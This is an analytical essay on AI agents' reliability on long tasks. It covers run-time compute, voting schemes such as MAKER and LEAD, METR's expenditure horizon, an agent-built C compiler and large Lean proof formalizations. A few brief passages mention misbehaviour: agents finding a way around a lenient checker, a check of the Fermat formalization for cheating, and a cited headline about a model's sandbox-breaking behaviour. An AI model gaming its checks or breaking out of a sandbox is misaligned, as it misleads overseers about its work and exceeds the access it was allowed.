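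OpenAI's success rates are harder to explain by differences in feedback. Its agents do better at communication than at building research infrastructure, even though code is usually easier to test than a written explanation. Task length may account for some of this gap, but a clear summary may also satisfy OpenAI's classifier more easily than code that has to run.

The best evidence for the second explanation is METR's finding that models improved noticeably within a year at designing evaluations, which is work no program can check. Either skills from checkable tasks carried over, or training with imperfect judges works better than the LessWrong post predicts. But explaining a failure by saying the task is hard to verify can easily become circular, if people call the task hard to verify because models fail at it. A better measure of that difficulty is how long a competent person needs to reach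 a verdict and how often two such people agree.

By that definition, designing an evaluation is probably only moderately hard to verify, but developers lack a cheap judge as good as METR's staff. Scoring philosophical arguments directly tests whether a model could be such a judge, and so far models do worse than people. If they catch up, judgment on tasks like these could improve quickly.

Other feedback is slow no matter who gives it. It can take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and a program's design may look fine until someone needs to change it. A better model could predict these outcomes more accurately, and developers could train agents on its predictions, but they would still have to wait for the outcomes to check them.

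## What extra run-time compute can and cannot fix

With a large budget, one can let a model reason for longer, run the same task many times, take votes, split the task into small pieces or assign a team of agents to it. How much this helps depends on the kind of failure. A random slip is easy to fix because a second attempt probably won't repeat it. A mistake that the model makes every time is much harder to fix, and some delays don't depend on the model.

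### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning helps when a model has all the information it needs but can't work out the answer in one go. In the running-sum experiment, no model could reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, but GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 with it. Reasoning helps much less when the model lacks a fact, such as which of two date formats a customer wants, unless it leads the model to ask.

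Extra run-time compute also does little for steps that are already easy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked several models for single moves in the Towers of Hanoi, a disk-stacking puzzle. Fairly small models without a separate reasoning stage made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in a thousand wrong when its response was shorter than about 700 tokens, but about one in ten when it was longer.

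The extra length is probably a symptom of the trouble, not its cause. Once a model got confused, it tended to overanalyze a simple position and repeat the same reasoning. Cutting off such a response and asking again takes less compute than letting it continue.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

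1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of at least one success in 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree cost $251, so 30 such runs would cost about $7,500. They could run in parallel, so the batch would still take about 14 hours.

But the 10 percent has to be the agent's chance of success on the task in question. Its average across tasks won't do, because agents succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance on each of half its tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is 10 percent, but 30 attempts at each task would solve only about half the tasks, and another 30 would add almost nothing.

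Someone or something also has to recognize the successful attempt. As in training, a lenient checker does the most harm when good work is rare. If a checker passes all good work and 5 percent of bad work, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being good, the first attempt to pass has only a 17 percent chance of being good. Running more attempts doesn't improve that chance. It makes it more likely that something will pass, and it gives the agent more chances to find a way around the check.

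Without a checking program, a person has to compare the attempts. If each one takes an hour to assess, 30 attempts take 30 hours, longer than many of these jobs would take by hand.

### Voting

Voting picks the most common answer, so it doesn't need a checker. It can work even if the model is usually wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30 percent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over four other answers, each wrong answer gets only 17.5 percent of the votes.

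In the version that Meyerson and colleagues use, voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

| Chance that one vote is right | Result with a lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
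| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 2% |

When the wrong answer is the more likely one, as in the bottom row, a longer vote makes the result worse.

The votes also have to be comparable. It is easy to check whether two moves in a puzzle are the same, but two agents rebuilding gotree will almost never write identical programs. Running all the programs on the same input and voting on the output would reveal where they disagree, but not the mistakes they share.

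### A million moves without an error

The most impressive use of voting is the main experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Earlier models that had to write out the whole solution themselves usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) and almost always failed beyond that.

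The new system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh call to the model:

1. The call receives a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It sees nothing else of the history.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. The scaffold throws the reply away if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The scaffold collects more replies until one of them is three votes ahead.
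5. The winning position goes into the next call.

With GPT-4.1 mini, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula for voting shows why a lead of three votes was enough. With one error in a thousand moves and no voting, the model would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. A lead of two votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a million, but the chance of a perfect solution is still only 35 percent. A lead of three cuts the chance of a wrong move to one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect solution to 99.9 percent. If the error rate before voting stayed at one in a thousand, a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four votes.

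The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, when the scaffold accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two replies were both wrong more often than they would be by chance. Discarding those replies removed some of these double errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

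The small steps are essential too. If a call had to produce many moves, most replies would contain an error, and few would match. Meyerson and colleagues derive how quickly the cost rises with the number of moves per call. With 99 percent accuracy per move and the same lead, asking for 100 moves per call costs 2.7 times as much in total as asking for one, and asking for 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much.

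But MAKER provides little evidence about whether an agent could complete a million steps of ordinary work. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to solve the puzzle. A short list of disks describes the position completely, and a model call needs no other memory. An agent rebuilding a program has to find its own strategy, and a single step may depend on decisions spread across thousands of lines of code.

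Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, and the puzzle is a good choice for that.

### Steps the model keeps getting wrong

A year later, the same approach failed on a puzzle with only a few hundred moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used Checkers Jumping, in which equal rows of red and blue checkers must swap places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each color. They supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes, much as MAKER does.

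The middle column of this table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the whole puzzle that way. The last column is for LEAD, their own method:

| Checkers of each color | Moves | One move per call, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Voting worked almost every time with 14 and 16 checkers and never with 15 or 17. If errors were random, success would have fallen gradually as the puzzle got longer. The model got most moves right nearly every time, but with 15 checkers it got a few of them wrong more than half the time, so voting settled on the wrong answer for those moves regardless of the number of votes.

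Splitting the work so finely also made it impossible to recover from errors. o4-mini often left out one checker when copying a long row of the same color. With 13 checkers of each color, the board has 27 cells, so a model given the earlier boards might detect that the new one had only 26. But the next call receives only the shortened board, so the model has no way to detect the missing checker.

LEAD gives the model a little more information. For each move, it first collects several independent replies, usually as many as there are checkers of one color. If they all agree, it accepts the move. Otherwise, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards any prediction that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest.

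Looking ahead helps because a wrong board can lead to contradictions a few moves later, which the model may notice and correct. GPT-5.2 was very accurate once it had made one correct move, and it sometimes got a hard move right when it reached that move from an earlier position. On larger boards, it did better when it wrote as many moves as it wanted before each restart than when it wrote one move per call.

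LEAD uses much more compute than ordinary voting. With 13 checkers of each color, it raised o4-mini's token use per solution from about 1.5 million to 7 million, but also raised its success rate from 0 to 76 percent. GPT-5.2 needed about 44 million tokens for the largest board in the table, or about 135,000 per move. For that board, Pushkin and Abbé also had to increase the number of first replies to 70, because smaller groups too often agreed on a wrong move.

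Most of o4-mini's errors came from writing down the new board rather than choosing the move. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of them, though they didn't test this. They also banned tools, and a few lines of code could have updated the board without error. Changes like these may take much less compute than generating several times as many tokens, so they are worth considering first.

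The best size for a piece of work therefore depends on what kind of errors the model makes. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was low on every move, so it could work on each move in isolation without harm. In Checkers Jumping, the model needed to see a few moves at once. In a real project, every copy of the model might misread a requirement in the same way, and the remedy may be to let the agent see later work that doesn't fit the misreading.

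Voting among different models could also help. Pushkin and Abbé found that the models they tested mostly had trouble with different moves. Suppose one of three models always gets a certain move wrong, while the other two are each right 99 percent of the time. Those two will outvote the third at least 98 percent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé didn't test such a group, and models trained on similar data may share more mistakes on ordinary work than they do on this puzzle.

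### What a larger budget buys in research

In 2024, RE-Bench gave people and agents the same research engineering problems and found that agents did better than people with small budgets but worse with large ones. PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether agents can reproduce research papers, found the same pattern. The agents in both studies are now out of date. In July 2026, METR used newer agents to develop a measure based on the budget at which people overtake them.

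METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same progress on a problem. On a smaller budget, the agent would make more progress. The budget includes labor, tokens and computing power for experiments, so a task can be expensive for an agent even if the model is cheap.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun. A person needs 16 hours for each 1 percent improvement. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. After more than $10,000 of spending, the six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000.

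If the human cost of each further 1 percent improvement stayed the same, $10,000 of human work would improve the record by about 4 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for the best agent. METR warns that its estimate of the human cost could be far off, but people would still do slightly better with that budget even if they cost twice as much as it assumes.

An agent that beats a person with $1,000 can't simply be run twice for twice the gain. METR compares the task to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second agent of the same kind. A person is slower but can reach more of the tree. If an agent can find only five improvements worth 0.2 percent each, it will gain 1 percent whether it has $3,000 or $30,000.

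The comparison also suggests that agents will look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on. This is one reason METR started from the March record and not a newer one.

In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the money went to experiments. METR had given the agents continuous access to four servers with powerful chips, and the agents probably ran more experiments than they needed. A better scaffold could make the same improvements much more cheaply, but METR doubts that it would lead to larger ones. The agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they had spent their budget.

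On METR's ordinary tasks, a small budget is usually enough. Redwood Research compared the cost of agents' successful runs with the cost of paying a person for the same task, and found that the ratio was no higher for longer tasks. Time horizons doubled about every three months even when spending was limited to one thirty-second of the human cost. At $150 an hour, a person would cost $6,000 for a 40-hour task, so an agent under that limit would have less than $190.

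Redwood's cost comparison leaves out failed runs. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, a customer pays for two runs per success on average, which is still cheap. Redwood allows that spending more might lengthen the horizons, but they have grown so far without agents costing nearly as much as people.

These results apply to agents working alone. According to The Decoder, METR expects that people who choose well when to use an agent could do better than either people or agents alone. But METR's earlier work found that people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

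In theory, the best plan is to pay for the agent until another dollar would achieve more if spent on a person, and then switch. METR points out that this switch should come before the expenditure horizon. At the horizon, the agent's total progress only equals what a person would have achieved for the same money, so the last few hundred dollars would probably have been better spent on a person.

Eventually, agents' progress may slow down no faster than people's. The curves would then never cross, and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this happened in all parts of AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

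### Teams of agents

A team of agents can do more work in the same time, and its members can check one another. Checking works best if they find errors before other agents build on them. Suppose ten agents each write one part of a program, and each part is correct 95 percent of the time. The chance that all ten are correct is 60 percent. If tests catch nine out of ten faulty parts and the agents repair them, that chance rises to 95 percent.

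MAKER takes this to an extreme by voting on every move before starting the next. Maurice Heumann's 17 agents could compare each function with the original game. That comparison was much more reliable than a reviewing agent that could be swayed by the other agents' comments.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may also share the author's mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, more copies of GPT-5.2 only confirmed the wrong move. A different model would probably be a better reviewer, especially if it inspects the result without first reading the author's explanation.

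Teams can also spread mistakes faster than a single agent would. If 17 agents all rely on the same wrong note about how the program stores its data, then after one hour, 17 hours of work depend on the error, compared with one hour for a lone agent. Agents working in parallel may also make incompatible decisions before seeing each other's work. A team of 17 has 136 pairs of agents, and although most pairs never touch the same code, someone has to keep track of those that do.

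These problems seem manageable for a project with many separate parts and good tests. A larger team helps less when nobody has worked out how to divide the work, because a wrong division affects everyone.

### Delays that more agents don't shorten

The votes in MAKER can run in parallel, but each move depends on the position left by the one before. If a move took two seconds, the whole puzzle would take 24 days. A faster model or faster chips would shorten that, but more copies of the model wouldn't. Software repairs must also happen in order when each one reveals the next fault. Thirty agents can try to fix the current fault at the same time, but they can't start on the next until a repair reveals it.

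Experiments can cause longer delays. A NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes, but an agent may need dozens of runs to distinguish a small improvement from noise. Running 64 in sequence takes about an hour and a half, though with enough machines they can all run at once. METR considers NanoGPT improvements fairly cheap to check. Testing how well a method works on a frontier model may require millions of dollars' worth of training.

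If such an experiment takes two weeks and its result determines what to try next, ten rounds take 20 weeks, however many tokens the agent uses to think between them. A company can test several ideas in each round, or try them on small models first and risk that the results won't hold for larger ones. An agent that chose its experiments better would need fewer rounds. Extra reasoning may help with that, but in the NanoGPT runs the agents' choice of ideas was already the weak point.

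People can also answer only so many questions. If an agent has five questions, each of which depends on the previous answer, and its manager replies once a day, getting the answers takes a working week. If 100 agents each need five minutes of the manager's time a day, the manager has more than eight hours of questions to answer every day. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's use of agents, measured at list prices, rose 62 percent between September and October 2026. Unless agents also need less help for each dollar spent on them, growth like that will soon use up the time people have to supervise them.

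AI companies may be finding ways around some of these delays, since METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead at Anthropic. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of each bottleneck, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has solved the problem of slow experiments or hasn't been held back by it yet.

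## Large bounded tasks that well-funded teams can complete

Some very large tasks involve little waiting for experiments or for people. In 2026, teams of agents wrote a compiler that can build the Linux operating system, and rewrote both the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a proof of about 15,000 pages so that a computer could check them. The agents took days or weeks on each job, which would have taken people months or years. However, agents inside OpenAI still fail at about half of the research tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

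The difference is mostly in the kind of task. A task is bounded if it has a fixed specification, partial progress that is easy to check, mistakes that are easy to undo, parts that agents can work on separately, and little need for new ideas. Rebuilding gotree comes close to meeting all five conditions. The original program doesn't change, and it defines what the new one should do. Tests show how much of the work is finished. An agent can restore earlier code if a change makes it worse, many of the 40 commands hardly affect one another, and the methods are already known.

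Each of these properties reduces one cause of failure on long tasks. An agent that loses track of a requirement can look it up again in a fixed specification. Quick checks expose an error before much work depends on it. If the parts can be separated, an agent can start each one with a nearly empty context window.

### Building tests and working against them

In an April post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt attributes agents' success on such tasks mainly to a simple loop. The agent writes or collects tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. It runs them, picks a failure, changes the code and runs them again. It keeps the change if it helps and breaks nothing, and otherwise restores the previous version. When it finds a fault that the tests missed, it adds a new test. The agent can go on like this for days, because a bad decision usually wastes only the time until the next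 round of tests.

The tests can be wrong too. An agent that misreads the specification may repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests, so the code passes despite the error. Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write tests separately and improving the tests throughout the project.

Greenblatt also distinguishes tasks that an agent can check itself from tasks that only the developer can check during training, such as a science question whose answer is hidden from the agent. He thinks agents do much worse on the second kind than on the first, and that the drop from the second kind to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller. If he is right, feedback during the task matters more than feedback in training.

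*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a large project that used this loop. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, which translates source code in the language C into instructions that a processor can run. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file, worked on its own copy of the code and merged the result with the others' work. The scaffold then started a new session with an empty context window. No agent was in charge, and most picked the next obvious problem.

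Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other parts of the agents' environment. The tests printed only a few lines, to save room in the context window. Because agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, a fast option ran a random 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could tell when a change had broken something, but different agents had different samples.

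The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All of them ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them unstuck with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine, and if it didn't, the agent could switch some of them back to GCC and try again. Halving the selection each time would find one bad file among a thousand in about ten builds, and each agent could look for a different bad file.

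A good test can therefore make a task separable when it didn't seem to be. But this test needed a working compiler to compare against, which a team designing a new programming language wouldn't have.

After two weeks, the compiler had 100,000 lines and could build Linux for three families of processors. It passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It also had serious defects. GCC produced more efficient programs even with all its optimizations turned off. For one early stage of starting Linux, the compiler's output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32, so it used GCC instead. New features and fixes often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the defects but did not fully succeed.

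The agents described in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) had some human help, since Carlini kept designing new tests in response to their mistakes. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) relays a review by compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed and concluded that AI is taking over the work of rewriting and translating code while design becomes more important.

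### Greenblatt's estimate and his own trials

Greenblatt estimated that on March 1, 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on bounded software tasks. The estimate assumes a good scaffold and a budget of roughly what a person would cost. He had previously expected horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but he revised that ratio to around 20 and thought well over 100 was plausible.

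Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, which implies that success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the 50% horizon is a working year of 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon is one eight-hour day. On METR's curve, the agent would then succeed at 73 percent of month-long tasks and 83 percent of week-long ones, so choosing shorter projects would only somewhat reduce the risk of failure. Greenblatt attributes most of the failures to some tasks being harder for AI than others, not to bad luck on a particular attempt.

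Part of the evidence came from his own trials, in which agents used a scaffold he had written to work on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 person-years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other looked likely to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Both had low-quality code.

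If 12 months was the most the agents achieved on projects of at least three years, they did no more than about a third of the work. Under METR's all-or-nothing scoring, both projects might count as failures. The trials are good evidence that agents can make months of progress, but weaker evidence that they can finish a job that takes several years.

The agents also had help from Greenblatt, who spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which measurements to use and what infrastructure to build, though he could reuse much of it for other projects. During the work he reminded the agents of their priorities, told them to continue and asked them to clean up their code. They tended to consider themselves finished before trying any serious improvements. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice a day would help considerably, although the agents weren't very good at using advice.

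A similar set-up achieved much less on an AI research task that people had already optimized well. The agent made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments, and was poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones deserved more effort. The task was easy to check, so the lack of ideas probably explains much of the difference.

### One long task or many short ones?

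A bounded task that takes a year of work may not require a year-long horizon. If a long series of people could finish the project by each working on it for one week and then leaving, an agent with a horizon of about a week could probably finish it too. When the project comes with tests and a reference program, a newcomer can pick a failing test, find out what the original program does, fix the new one and check that nothing else broke.

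How well this works depends on how long each newcomer needs to understand the project. Suppose the project would take one person 2,000 hours:

- If each newcomer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week learning the code, 24 hours are left for useful work. Finishing takes 84 people and 3,360 hours.
- If learning takes 36 hours, only four are left. Finishing takes 500 people and 20,000 hours.
- If learning takes the whole week, they never finish.

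Carlini's compiler is strong evidence for this view. The agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which started with an empty context window and produced an average of only 70,000 tokens, so no single agent worked on the compiler for two weeks. The defects are also what one would expect from many newcomers, who would write code that passed the tests but was hard to extend.

On this stricter definition, the horizon for bounded software tasks in early 2026 was probably closer to several days than to a year. The definition matters for predicting what agents will do next, though a customer may not care, because a compiler is just as useful whether one agent or 2,000 wrote it. Greenblatt notes that software with many processes running at once, or with complicated algorithms, is much harder to build in small increments. Agents should do worse on such projects than on a compiler that takes people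 the same time, because less of the necessary understanding fits into a note for the next session.

### Two enormous proofs

Proofs can be checked unusually well. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in full detail, and its kernel, a small program, checks every logical step. Translating an existing proof into Lean, or formalizing it, is slow work for people because published proofs skip steps and rely on earlier results that nobody has formalized.

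A proof is also easy to divide. An agent can assume a theorem that nobody has proved in Lean yet, build on it and leave its proof to another agent. Lean can report any proofs still missing at the end.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, 29,500 of which are used in the final proof. The human mathematical input was occasional short instructions about what to do next. The agents also had a detailed published version of the proof to follow.

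Their first attempts had failed. The agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then gave them Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of statements linked by proofs. Agents could see what to prove next and search plain-language descriptions for theorems to reuse.

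A shared record of the work seems to have mattered more to the proof than additional tokens would have. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* argues that the platform was the only difference between failure and success. That is probably too strong, since Anthropic also credits a scaffold for running many agents, and about 7 percent of the proof's substantive lines came from the failed attempts.

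In November, 1,000 agents using Claude Fable 5.2 formalized the theorem again in 30 hours, as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports. That was almost nine times as fast as the first formalization. The model was newer and the first proof was already public, so we can't attribute the whole speedup to the larger team.

The largest of these projects is Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The theorem is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and show the initial plan they gave the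 agents.

Even this formalization wasn't pure translation, because the published proof was an imperfect specification. Most of its errors were minor, but the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and take a different route for one of them, which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The work also produced a new result in group theory.

| | C compiler | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
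|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 weeks | 11 days | 24 days |
| Agents | 16 | Dozens | Dozens |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Cost of running the agents | Just under $20,000 | About $300,000 | Perhaps $1 million |
| Human direction | One researcher designed the tests and scaffold | Occasional short instructions | Staff supplied a plan and directed the agents |
| Check | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Lean | Lean |

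The two larger costs are rough estimates. The Next Web got $300,000 by multiplying the six billion tokens that the Fermat agents wrote by the list price of a similar model. This leaves out the tokens the agents read, and Anthropic pays less than list price for its own model. The $1 million estimate assumes that the finite simple groups cost as much per line as Fermat did.

None of these figures includes the cost of labor. If all 31 of Axiom's contributors had worked full time during the 24 days, their labor would have cost about $630,000 at $150 an hour, not counting preparation. For comparison, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

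Buzzard compiled Anthropic's code, ran the standard checker and looked for signs of cheating. He found none, but said that the formalization adds nothing to the mathematics. The code also can't go in its current form into Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. People still have to decide whether a proof that Lean has confirmed is worth building on, and Mathlib already has around 3,000 proposed changes waiting. Its reviewers are also reluctant to read AI-generated code.

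Axiom's later work on the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, was closer to building a library. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents turned the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The staff set a loose hierarchy, and the agents found tasks they could do in parallel. The definitions had to fit together across the whole library, which worried the staff at the start. At first, an in-house expert had to teach the agents good ways to write the mathematics.

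### Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026

With less than a month left in the year, the forecast of a 50% horizon of years to decades looks plausible, at least at its lower end. METR's general horizon is now about one work week. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's ratio of 20 gives 20 weeks, and multiplying by 100 gives about two years. Greenblatt expected the horizon on bounded tasks to grow faster than METR's because agents can recover from mistakes. If it has, the ratio should have risen since March.

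One finished project is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people expected to take years. Mediasat also describes a prototype operating system that Fable 5.2 wrote from an empty folder by coordinating more than 1,000 helper agents for eight days. It boots on a laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and an installer. A single engineer would probably need at least a year to write it, though a prototype has to meet a much looser standard than a product.

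But a list of successes can't establish a 50% horizon, because that requires a success rate. Companies choose which projects to try and which results to announce. If Anthropic had tried ten projects of this size and announced the three that worked, the public evidence would look the same as if it had tried only those three. A proper test of the forecast would count both successes and failures on a random sample of year-long bounded tasks.

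Greenblatt's prediction of much lower reliability seems right. On the Alibaba test of changes to existing software, GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in only about a quarter of the tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model's score on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 as 49.1 percent, up from 32.4 percent for Fable 5.1. These tasks may be less bounded than the ones he meant, but agents that can write an operating system still fail at many ordinary software tasks.

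### Results that needed new ideas

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) disproved two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps for n numbers, and the new method reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. If nothing else changed, 3SUM on a list of a million numbers would take only about 1 percent fewer steps. But researchers had assumed that neither exponent could be reduced, and had used those assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard, including comparing two tree-shaped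 structures. Those arguments no longer work in their original form.

This task had a fixed goal and a result that experts could check, but no obvious measure of partial progress, because a method that almost works leaves the exponent at 2. It also needed an idea that experts had missed for decades. That idea may have been a new combination of familiar tools, since *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) draws on work from 1981 to 2024.

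Other results from the fall also went well beyond translation. OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that smaller groups first tackled related but easier problems. About 10,000 agents then worked on the main problem for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with Claude in November, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read.

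AI systems can therefore succeed at tasks that need new ideas, though that need probably affects cost and reliability. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, almost 22 times as many as the Fermat agents. At the price The Next Web used for Fermat, those tokens would cost $6.5 million. Two projects from different companies aren't enough to establish a general ratio, but discovering a proof should usually cost more than formalizing a known one.

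The success rate is harder to estimate. Mehta reports that OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts in October, but estimating the rate also requires the number of problems its agents attempted. In Epoch AI's study, agents had to invent one particular training method, and their results fell far short of the human method.

Both kinds of work need ideas, but ideas are much easier to test in mathematics. A company can try thousands of problems and approaches, use Lean to reject the wrong proofs, and keep the rest, since failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct. Testing a training method takes expensive, noisy experiments, so an agent can try far fewer ideas. Of the five properties, a cheap and reliable check probably matters most, because it can make up for many bad ideas.

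Finding security flaws has some of the same advantages, since people can confirm a flaw that an agent finds. But finding nothing doesn't prove that a program is safe. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3 percent. Mediasat reports that the two models were about equal on Anthropic's other security tests. These figures come from the developer, not an official evaluation, and without the budgets we can't tell from them how much extra compute would help.

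### Classifying four tasks

The five properties give quite different predictions for four jobs that might each take a person a year:

| | Translating a codebase | Formalizing a proof | Running a business | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap checks of partial progress | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Mistakes easy to undo | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
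| Separable parts | Mostly | Yes, with a plan | Partly | Partly |
| Little need for new ideas | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |

Translating a codebase from one programming language to another is a bounded task because the old program is the specification and agents can run both versions on the same inputs. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a service that started about 26 times faster after Fable 5.2 helped rewrite it from Python to Rust. The main dangers are behavior that no test covers and code that people find hard to maintain. A team should probably spend its time on the tests and the overall design and leave most of the translation to agents.

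Formalizing a proof is even better suited to agents, because Lean checks every step, not just a sample of inputs. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean means what mathematicians intend. If the published proof has a serious gap, closing it may require new mathematics, as it did in the classification of finite simple groups.

Running a business for a year is not a bounded task, although many of its parts are. The bank balance is easy to measure, but it can rise this month because of a decision that drives customers away next month. An agent can cancel some orders, but it can't easily win back a customer it has misled. Purchasing, pricing and advertising also affect one another. AI systems are far from reliable even on the separate parts. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9 percent. Extra agents can compare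 suppliers or draft replies, but they still have to wait to see how customers behave later in the year.

Choosing a research direction is the least bounded of the four. There is no specification for a good direction, and a promising early result may lead nowhere. Whether compute can help depends on how long each test takes and how much it costs. If testing a direction takes a week and $5,000, a company can test ten at once for $50,000 and continue with the best. If each test takes a year and most of the company's computing power, it can run only one, and someone has to choose which direction to test before there is evidence to compare them.
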